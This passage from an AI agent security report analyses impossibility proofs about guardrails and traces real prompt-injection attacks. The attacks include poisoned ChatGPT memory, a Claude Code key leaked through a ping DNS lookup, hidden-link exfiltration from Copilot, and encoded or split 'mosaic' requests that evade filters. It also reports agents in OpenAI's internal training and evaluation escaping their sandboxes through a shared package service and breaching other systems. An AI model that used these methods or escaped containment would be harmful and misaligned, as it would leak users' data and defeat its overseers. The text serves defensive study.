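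### Agents without a fixed plan

The largest group this comparison excludes is agents whose model chooses every tool call. These agents have no plan before they read untrusted content, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The usual design is the ReAct loop, in which the model requests a tool call, reads the result, and decides what to do next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex this way. Codex adds each tool's output to the prompt, and the model keeps requesting calls until it produces a message for the user.

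Studies of source code suggest that this exclusion covers most coding agents. All 11 systems in *Harness Engineering* (2026) use variations of ReAct, and those with a planning mode add it to that loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the model chooses the next tool at every iteration in both Codex and OpenCode. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) finds that only seven of 13 agents use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure, but several of the others use similar loops within phases of a larger workflow.

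Business agents look more suitable for this comparison. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the agents followed predefined workflows, and only one explored without constraints, in a sandbox. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

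We cannot conclude that Dongol's framework covers 80% of business agents. The insurance agent completes each subtask autonomously, so the model may still choose its own calls within a step. A fixed workflow also does not guarantee that a monitor controls every call and read. Pan and colleagues found their first cases through their professional contacts and collected data between April and November 2025. They warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

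A ReAct agent rebuilt around a fixed plan could no longer do some of its work. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose call to an online service fails because the service has changed. To finish the task, the agent has to read the new documentation and revise its plan, whereas an agent with a fixed plan may keep repeating the failed call. All 60 tasks in the benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) require planning of this kind, and agents with defences that rely on an initial plan complete far fewer of them than an undefended agent does.

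*Trident* (2026) reports results from a benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content, for example "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". CaMeL, which writes its program before reading the content, completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. The fixed plan is one reason. Another is CaMeL's data-flow policy, which in 574 runs blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. The tasks were also chosen to be hard for such designs. In AgentDojo, an older and widely used benchmark, only 20 of 97 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content.

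The same paper offers a different guarantee for agents that revise their plans. The planning model never reads untrusted text and receives only answers from fixed lists, such as yes or no. A monitor counts how many bits of information these answers and other feedback could carry. If everything outside the attacker's control is held fixed, β bits for answers and σ bits for other feedback let the attacker choose among at most 2^(β+σ) visible courses of action. This bound can be very loose. The median run on the new benchmark used at least 19 bits for answers alone, which allows more than 500,000 courses of action. According to *Trident*, the security in its tests came from the tool policy, user review and hiding the text from the planning model, not from the limit on bits. The guarantee restricts what an attacker can make the agent do, so it applies to hijacking but not to confidentiality,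 the only property Dongol's theorems protect.

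## Proofs that some forms of AI security are impossible

Dongol's theorems guarantee confidentiality for a few carefully built agents. Other researchers have tried to prove that some guarantees are impossible, however well engineers build the system. Much of the mathematics is sound, but its practical implications depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### Gödel's theorem applied to guardrails

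A guardrail is a rule, filter or classifier that blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev works, announced it in June. According to the announcement, there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system ignore its rules.

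In the paper, an organisation has a policy that divides all prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A system is secure if attackers cannot stop it from processing acceptable prompts and blocking unacceptable ones. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. The checker accepts T, written C(T, p) = 1, if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. Theorem 2 states that for every checker there is a true statement about something the policy forbids that the checker never accepts, whatever proof it receives.

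The proof has six steps:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If one of them were the longest, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a whole number n. For each unacceptable prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
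4. Write a search program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
5. Apart from the number n, this program has a fixed length, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits.
6. If the program ever output a prompt x, then a program shorter than n bits would output x, and T would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker never accepts T for any of the prompts for which it is true.

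Suppose the checker and the search together take a million bits. If we set n to 2 million, which takes 21 bits to write, the whole program is about 1,000,021 bits long, which is much less than n.

This form of Gödel's theorem comes from a 1974 paper by Gregory Chaitin, and the reasoning works. Step 4 oddly requires the search program to recognise unacceptable prompts, which guardrails supposedly cannot do perfectly, but this is easy to repair by having the program search all prompts instead.

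### From an unprovable statement to a jailbreak

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Nobody appears to have published a reply, so the objections that follow come from this report's own check of the steps of the proof.

The main objection is that T concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail never needs to determine that length. For example, a prompt could consist of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by 3 million random bits written out as text. Almost certainly, no program of 2 million bits or fewer outputs that prompt, and the checker in the example above can never prove that none does. But a filter that looks for the word "bomb" still blocks the prompt immediately.

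Vassilev mentions a more relevant statement, that x is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. If the proof had used that statement, it would have shown that a checker cannot recognise every unacceptable prompt. Even then, a cautious guardrail could block any prompt it could not prove acceptable.

Suppose a policy forbids exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb". There are infinitely many of them, so every step of the proof applies and Theorem 2 is true. But a few lines of code enforce this policy perfectly, and no prompt can evade them. A single rule can cover infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's contrast between the finite number of rules and the endless variety of language doesn't show that some prompt must evade the rules.

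A guardrail that blocks everything also defeats every attack, and Theorem 2 still holds for it. This contradicts the claim in NIST's announcement that every defence has some prompt that can defeat it, but it is a weaker objection to the paper, whose definition of alignment also requires the system to process acceptable prompts. The filter for "bomb" is a better counterexample because it satisfies both requirements under its own policy.

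One could reply that companies care about what a prompt means, not which words it contains. Vassilev describes many attacks that exploit this, such as role play, metaphor, exaggerated politeness, and forbidden words drawn with keyboard symbols. These attacks are good evidence that filters for meaning are fragile, but the proof does not use them. A proof about meaning has to connect the policy to a question known to be hard.

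### Finite context windows

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, the context window, and Vassilev's Theorem 3 makes the same claim for such models. A window of a million tokens, at four characters per token, holds about 32 million bits. A program only slightly longer than a prompt can print it, so for n much above 32 million, T is false for every prompt that fits. Vassilev handles this case in the proof by pointing out that the checker never accepts T. That is correct, but a checker is supposed to reject false statements, and the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

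For smaller n, T may be true for some prompts. The argument then works only if the search program, which includes the checker, is shorter than n. In this example, the checker would have to fit into about 4 megabytes. A compact proof checker might fit, and the proof then gives a true statement that the checker cannot verify, although the statement is again about the length of programs. A guardrail that contains a language model with billions of parameters is far too large. Vassilev lets n grow until the search program is short by comparison, but a finite window limits n.

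Theorem 3 also cannot hold for every checker if T is a statement of this kind. With finitely many prompts, T is true for only finitely many combinations of x and n. A checker with a table of all these combinations would accept every one. Nobody could compile that table in practice, but the theorem is supposed to cover any checker.

Based on this work, NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new hostile prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues are a good reason to follow it. The theorem isn't a reason to update guardrails, because an updated guardrail is still a checker to which the theorem applies. Vassilev stresses that the proof does not give attackers a method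 for finding prompts that work.

### Policies that no program can decide

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make the connection that Vassilev's proof lacks. They consider a guard that reads a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, so a guard that blocks everything does not qualify. They prove that for a model that can produce any finite text,

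an exact guard exists ⟺ the policy is decidable

A policy is decidable if some program can always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether a given text is forbidden. If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide the policy. To check whether a text w is forbidden, we run the model on every possible prompt with every possible random choice until it outputs w, then see whether the guard blocks it. The search must end because the model can produce any text.

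An algorithm can always determine whether a text contains a banned phrase, but policies about what programs do when they run are usually undecidable, by a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. For example, a program that performs a long calculation and then deletes Alice's files is harmful exactly if the calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) was early to apply Rice's theorem to language models, which can write programs on request.

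Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that tests the even numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century, is true. Watching the program could reveal a violation but could never prove that none will occur. Pérez-Acle also proves that any correct rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. Unlike in Vassilev's theorem, the statement that cannot be certified here is about safety itself.

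Amer and colleagues show that when a policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a table of corrections would make it exact, and the policy would be decidable. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

These infinite sets may still matter little in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate, because the texts that a guard misjudges may rarely occur. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the check, not from typical ones. This is more reassuring about accidents than about attackers, who can choose the program.

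The theorem also requires a model that can produce texts of any length. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many can be forbidden, so an exact guard exists for any policy, although there may be no practical way to find or run it. Similarly, Pérez-Acle shows that limiting how long programs can run makes every rule about them checkable, but that a checker that is always right must take nearly as long as that limit on some programs.

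### Coded replies and harmless parts

Real outputs are limited in length, so Glukhov and colleagues offer a different argument that does not require unlimited texts. A user can ask a model to encode its answer. In one of their examples, the user sends "all animals are equal" with every letter moved three places along the alphabet and requests a reply in a similar code. They argue that if instructions for tax fraud are forbidden, an encoded version should also be forbidden to anyone who can decode it.

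They then prove that a filter with access only to the output must permit everything or nothing. Suppose it permits a text w and forbids a text y. Some code turns y into w, and the model may have used that code to produce w. If the user knows the code, w conveys the forbidden content and must be forbidden too. The filter cannot determine from the output which codes the user knows, so no text is safe to permit.

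The conclusion is too strong if "code" means any rule. A rule could turn a whole bomb recipe into "Nice weather today", but the user could decode it only with a codebook that already contains the recipe, so the output would give them no new information. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a practical attacker needs a code that works without knowing the answer beforehand, such as encryption. An encrypted answer conveys new information, and a filter without the key cannot decrypt it. The filter could block everything that does not look like ordinary language, but this would also block some legitimate data. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect the request for encryption, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters.

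Their other attack, which they call Mosaic Prompts, splits a forbidden request into permitted ones. Their example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, a user asks for a function that saves keystrokes to a file, a function that emails a file to a server, and an email inviting the recipient to download an attachment. Each has legitimate uses, but together they provide most of what the attack needs. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination.

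In the extreme case, the model is allowed only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks it to write the forbidden text privately, convert it to binary digits, and say "yes" if the first digit is 1. Repeating this for each digit recovers the whole text. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, takes 16,000 questions. This assumes that the model produces exactly the same text every time and that nothing blocks the questions. A limit on questions per user or a monitor that linked a user's conversations would slow the attack.

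Mosaic Prompts also require the user to know how the parts fit together. A model that can output every letter of the alphabet has not revealed a recipe to someone who does not know what order to put the letters in. The attack is most useful to people who understand the plan but lack the skill to carry out each part. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, controlling access and monitoring users, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

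### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that could work in principle may still need too much computing time to be practical. Ball, Gluch and colleagues study filters under this kind of limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). Their co-author Shafi Goldwasser helped to invent semantic security. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it guards. They argue that if the filter were as powerful as the model, one could use the filter's own model instead, but would then need to make that model safe. They also require the filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

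Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. The person who sets the puzzle multiplies two secret primes to get a number N, picks a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by N at each step. The primes give the setter a shortcut, but anyone without them has no known way to avoid doing the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

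For example, let the primes be 7 and 11, so N is 77, and start with 2. Squaring ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77. The setter, who knows the primes, can work out that the remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and many more squarings.

An attacker sets a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The answer is the key that decrypts a harmful request. A suitable encoding of the puzzle and the encrypted request looks like random bits to anyone who cannot solve the puzzle.

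The attacker then hides these bits in ordinary language. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words, for example starting with "Hi" if the next bit is 0 and "Hello" if it is 1. The attacker runs the same program but replaces the random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the resulting prompt looks just like an innocent one. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A fast filter that could pick out these prompts could also tell the hidden bits from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle takes a long time to solve.

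The theorem proves that such a model exists, though Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. It follows that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible model. This does not prove that a filter on Alice's assistant must fail, since ordinary models do not check greetings for puzzles. The result matters most when the buyer does not trust the supplier or when someone may have tampered with the training. Ball and colleagues compare it with a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that also seemed contrived until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

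If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no efficient filter can detect the hidden request, even if the filter is slower than the model. This version relies on a weaker cryptographic assumption, but it requires the model to cooperate with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, one can construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm is again hidden in a puzzle, this time one too hard for any efficient program. A reader without the secret primes could not solve it either, so the theorem fits harm that is hard to predict, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers, rather than a bomb recipe that someone can read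 and use.

They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. These conclusions go further than what the theorems prove. A particular model may have a good filter even though no filter works for all models, and the main theorem leaves open whether a filter with as much computing time as the model could succeed.

### Defences that rewrite the prompt

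A filter could try to destroy a hidden message by rewording every prompt, such as by changing each "Hello" to "Hi". Ball and colleagues extend their result to such filters using watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives any efficient filter limited to those edits. This condition is hard to meet, since they say that fully provable watermarking is beyond the current state of the art.

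A wrapper is a program that modifies prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no wrapper can do all three of the following: change similar prompts in similar ways (a property called continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe below 0.5. The wrapper leaves prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5 and is therefore unsafe. If danger rises steeply enough beyond that point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

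Continuity is a strange requirement for a security filter. A filter that passes one prompt and refuses a nearly identical one is not continuous, so this theorem does not apply to it. The result is a reason to prefer refusing prompts near the boundary over gently rewording them, although deciding where the boundary lies is still difficult.

### Three claims about impossibility

People use results like these to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that no filter can perfectly enforce a policy about meaning. The proofs support this for some precisely defined policies, such as a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, if the model can write programs of any length. If program length is limited, a perfect filter exists in principle, but whether anyone could build and run it in practice is an open question.

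Impossibility proofs apply less directly to harm in the everyday sense. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact guard can block the messages that would lead a recipient to harmful actions, but their proof assumes a recipient that carries out any program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that this is not a theorem about persuading people. A theorem about "harmful" text also requires a definition of "harmful", and some definitions may be decidable.

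NIST's announcement suggests a different claim, that no fixed defence can last forever. None of these proofs establishes this in general, since a filter for a banned word never needs an update if the policy forbids only that word. Updates would not solve the problem for an undecidable policy either, because the new guard is still wrong about infinitely many texts, however many errors the update corrects. In practice, fixed defences fail because attackers discover new methods and companies change the model, tools and policy. Even a proof of impossibility may apply only to one design. The proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, for example, does not apply to a system that enforces a separation between instructions and data.

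*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) comes close to the strongest claim, that no kind of AI security can be proved. It argues that absolute verification of a fixed general AI is structurally impossible, and that neither self-modification nor a more capable supervisor avoids the obstacle. It relies on Rice's theorem for systems without limits and on a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot for finite ones. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether some finite structure satisfies it. Because the structure may be of any finite size, the theorem does not rule out verifying a particular machine of known size. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result about access control has the same limit.

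Existing proofs contradict the strongest claim of impossibility. Cohen and colleagues certify, with a stated probability of error, that small changes to a picture cannot change its label. Dongol's fence theorem guarantees that private data is protected against every injection of a certain kind, regardless of its content. Neither result requires deciding what an arbitrary text means. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can observe and stop every action.

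Pérez-Acle describes what a gatekeeper can still achieve when exact classification is impossible. The gatekeeper must allow some programs because users depend on them, and must refuse others. The remaining programs are safe, but nobody needs them. The gatekeeper therefore needs only a checkable list that contains every program in the first group and none in the second, and it may refuse any program not on the list. For Alice, the list might include programs that summarise her mail without web access, and exclude a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture.

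## How attacks pass through several layers of a system

Most of the impossibility proofs concern a single guard that reads a text and either passes or blocks it. In a product like Alice's assistant, that guard would be one of many components. Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that risks arise from the whole stack through which data, prompts, tools, memories and user authority interact. They sort attacks into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment. The stage matters because the same text can be harmless in a chatbot without tools but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They also warn that safe components can interact unsafely when a model chains them together.

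The survey classifies representative papers instead of counting incidents, so it does not show how common such attacks are. It also leaves out ordinary software flaws unless a language model changes their path or impact. Another survey, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), assigns each vulnerability to the main layer where it arises and separately marks those that spread. The two approaches are compatible because a flaw can arise in one layer and do damage in another. Tracing real attacks shows how much each layer contributes.

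Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the following three attacks. The vendors have since closed the routes he used.

### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT can store facts about a user, such as name and age, and recall them in later conversations. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, this memory feature is on by default. In 2024, Rehberger used it in an attack he named SpAIware, which turned a single visit to a web page into lasting surveillance. The attack starts when a user of the Mac app asks ChatGPT to read the attacker's page, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

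| Layer | What it did as designed | False assumption in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Supplied the text of the page | Instructions in the prompt come from the user |
| Model | Called the memory tool, as the page instructed | A request to remember something reflects the user's wishes |
| Tools | Stored the text as a memory | Stored memories are trustworthy |
| Connecting software | Added the memory to every new conversation | The memory is a standing request from the user |
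| Model | Put the user's messages into the address of an invisible image | An image in a reply is safe to load |
| Deployment (Mac app) | Loaded the image, which sent the messages to the attacker | |

OpenAI had known about the last step since April 2023, when Rehberger reported that images could leak data. In December 2023 it introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display. Each app had to run this check itself, and at first only the web version did. The Mac and Android apps, released later, also lacked it. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that web pages could write false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. A month later he demonstrated the two weaknesses together, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

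Running the check in the Mac app would have stopped this attack. The fix did not stop web pages from writing memories, and the check still let some information through. Protecting the memory instead would have achieved less, because it would have kept the page from leaking later conversations but not from leaking the current one through an image.

### Claude Code and DNS requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files in the current project without asking, but normally needed the developer's approval to run a command. The exceptions were a list of supposedly harmless commands, including ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable.

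Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* demonstrates an attack that starts with an instruction in a source file the agent analyses. The model follows the instruction, finds a secret key in the project's settings, and runs ping, a command that contacts another computer, with the key as part of that computer's name. The connecting software recognises ping and skips the approval. The developer's machine then looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and the query travels to a server that the domain's owner controls. The attacker owns this domain and reads the key in the query.

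Each permission was reasonable only with a restriction that the system lacked. Reading project files freely is safe if their contents cannot leave the machine, and approving ping automatically is safe if nobody can put a secret in the hostname. The model refused Rehberger's first, direct attempts and would not contact well-known security-testing sites, but it complied once he disguised the access to the settings file and used an ordinary domain.

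The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist", but adds that reliable exploitation requires untrusted content in the model's context. Rehberger proposed removing ping and three similar commands from the list. This would have stopped the attack at one layer if the developer refused the command when asked to approve it. Anthropic fixed the flaw 11 days after his report.

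### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's documents and mail. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that begins when an attacker sends the user an email and the user asks Copilot about it. The email contains instructions for the model to search for another message, such as one with a login code. The search tool finds that message because the user has access to it. The model then writes a link whose address contains the message in characters that the screen does not show. When the user clicks what looks like an ordinary link, the browser sends the hidden text to the attacker.

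The search tool was built to follow the model's instructions, on the assumption that the model was acting for the user. The display turned addresses into links on the assumption that users could see what they were clicking. When Rehberger reported only the hidden characters in January 2024, Microsoft closed the case as low severity the next day. It opened a new case after he demonstrated the complete attack in February. An invisible character does little harm by itself, so the problem looked minor when each component was judged separately.

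Removing clickable links would have stopped this attack. Microsoft did not explain its fix, but links disappeared from Copilot's replies. Blocking automatic searches would have protected the other messages but not the text already in the conversation. Removing only the hidden characters would have made the theft easier to notice, but the attacker could have encoded the data in visible characters instead.

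Prompt injection remained possible, and in 2025 Aim Security found another way to get data out of the same product. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the new attack, which needed no click. The email got past Microsoft's injection filter, and links written in an alternative format got past the software meant to remove them. An image then loaded automatically through a Microsoft domain that the security policy allowed, so a Microsoft service fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed this too and reported no known use against customers.

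### Recurring mechanisms

All three attacks begin with instructions and data arriving through the same channel. Natanzi and Tang trace the weakness to natural language, which these systems use for data, instructions, policies, evidence and plans. A web page, a source file and an email each supplied commands without any change in format.

The model also acts with its user's authority, which makes it a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers could run a shared compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

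In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then held authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Under this scheme, the compiler could not have overwritten the billing file on the customer's behalf, because the customer would have had no token for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

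Natanzi and Tang call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in agents. Tokens help less here because Copilot had legitimate permission to search the mail and to write links, and the model determined how to combine them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C therefore advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

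The deputy can also be ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when some of the models' safeguards were off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without open internet access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used the service's network access to send their own requests and its shared storage to communicate with one another. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, so this failure between layers did not depend on an injected instruction.

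Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together open an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The three traced products met all of them. Willison lists 17 reported cases since April 2023 and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. The trifecta is useful because a user can check for it without understanding the model. But it describes capabilities, not layers, and a single component can have all three. GitHub's official connector for agents, for example, could read public comments, read private code, and publish changes. The trifecta also covers only theft, so it does not apply to an agent that pays a forged invoice.

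### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares eleven attacks with five security principles. Least privilege gives a component only the permissions its task needs. Tamper resistance protects the trusted computing base. Complete mediation requires the system to check every request. Secure information flow keeps sensitive data out of untrusted places. The "human weak link" principle requires a design that accounts for human mistakes.

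| Attack | What happened | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Mail left through a link | Least privilege, mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A coding agent put its file system online | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT SpAIware | Memory carried spying instructions | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own settings to run commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
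| DeepSeek | A chatbot's output ran as a script and stole a login token | Mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A terminal obeyed control codes in a model's output | Mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A browsing agent copied personal data to an attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, secret leaks | A coding agent sent out secrets with its own tools | Least privilege, information flow |
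| Cursor AgentFlayer | A support ticket made a code editor leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | A key left in a DNS request | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got an agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

In the paper's table, nine attacks break two principles and two break three, for a total of 24 violations, including 11 of information flow and six of least privilege. The paper's descriptions of the cases do not fully match the table. The descriptions list three principles for SpAIware, four for Cursor and only one for Operator, which brings the overall total to 26. Every attack therefore breaks at least two principles according to the table, but not according to the descriptions.

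The researchers chose the eleven cases themselves and call them representative. Rehberger, a co-author who looks for attacks that start with prompt injection, had reported ten of them. The table shows that such attacks break several principles, but it does not show what share of all AI vulnerabilities they make up. The number of principles an attack breaks can also differ from the number of faulty layers. NVD, for example, attributes the Claude Code leak to a single list.

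Humans appear as the weak link only twice, although human approval is a common fallback. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. Midway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automated reviewer at the time, but the result is still a reason for caution about relying on human approval to protect Claude Code's users from a suspicious ping.

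### Flaws in a single component

By contrast, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, reviewed by hand 2,888 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Only 116 were related to language models, and attacks on only 41 of those depended on a model's behaviour. In 20 of the 41, software ran code or expressions that the model had written.

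In some of the other 75, the source of the fault is obvious. In one, an attacker could exploit InvokeAI, an image-generation program, by getting it to load a malicious model file. The attack did not require any model output, and the weakness, unsafe handling of untrusted files, is much older than language models. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found a comparable problem in Claude Code. When a developer opened a project, settings stored in it could run commands and steal the developer's Anthropic key. The fault was in how the program handled those settings, and the attacker did not need to trick the model.

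These databases mostly record flaws in software packages, so they are likely to miss attacks on hosted products such as ChatGPT. They also describe the faulty code better than how an attack reaches it. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories and found no new type of coding error. Of the 100 advisories it classified by risks specific to language models, 37% combined several risks, such as prompt injection and excessive permissions. The standard record has no field that shows whether a model was involved.

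RAND's judgement that most failures come from the glue code fits the 41 cases fairly well, because most of them involve software that trusted a model's output. In the wider record, ordinary bugs in ordinary components appear to be far more common. However, 51.2% of the 41 cases were rated critical, a much larger share than in the comparison groups, so a count of bugs understates the importance of these cases.

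### What one repair achieves

An attack can need several layers to succeed and still be easy to stop in one. Each traced leak required every part of this condition:

leak = (model reads the instruction) AND (model obeys) AND (private data is within reach) AND (an exit is open)

Blocking any part of the chain stops the leak, so a longer chain gives defenders more chances to stop it. The 41 vulnerabilities support this, because each has a fixed version of the affected component. Such repairs can be difficult, though. When Ma and colleagues had AI agents write patches, an average of 72.3% passed the security tests or the functional tests but not both.

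An attack that passes through several layers may also involve a fault in only one. Willison describes a leak in Salesforce's agent product, where hostile text in a customer enquiry made the model put data into an image address. Salesforce blocked images from unknown sites, but its list of trusted sites included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received the data. The attack also used the model and the display, but the clear fault was in the list of trusted sites.

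Stopping a whole class of attacks is harder, because "an exit is open" is itself a list of alternatives:

exit = image OR link OR DNS request OR email OR ...

Closing one exit stops the attack that used it but leaves other exits open. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, sent a user's inbox data out directly from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that monitoring on the user's own computer could miss this. Even a carefully restricted exit can leak. Anthropic let Claude's chat product open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic then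 stopped Claude from following such links.

A system can restrict all its outgoing channels together. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests without relying on a model's judgement, but users lose some functions and injected text can still distort an answer. The alternative is to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. In a commissioned test of Claude Code's automated reviewer, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. This is a strong result, but the test used 72 prepared scenarios, and the earlier record of adaptive attacks is a reason for caution. Willison doubts that the reviewer could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch test files using a second, malicious package, because developers routinely follow such instructions.

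An attack can succeed even when no single rule is obviously wrong. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its own user without approval, which seems harmless because the user is entitled to the data. But the user's mail display loaded images from external sites. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent write a message with private download links in an image address, and opening the message would send those links to the attacker.

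## Why secure components can form an insecure system

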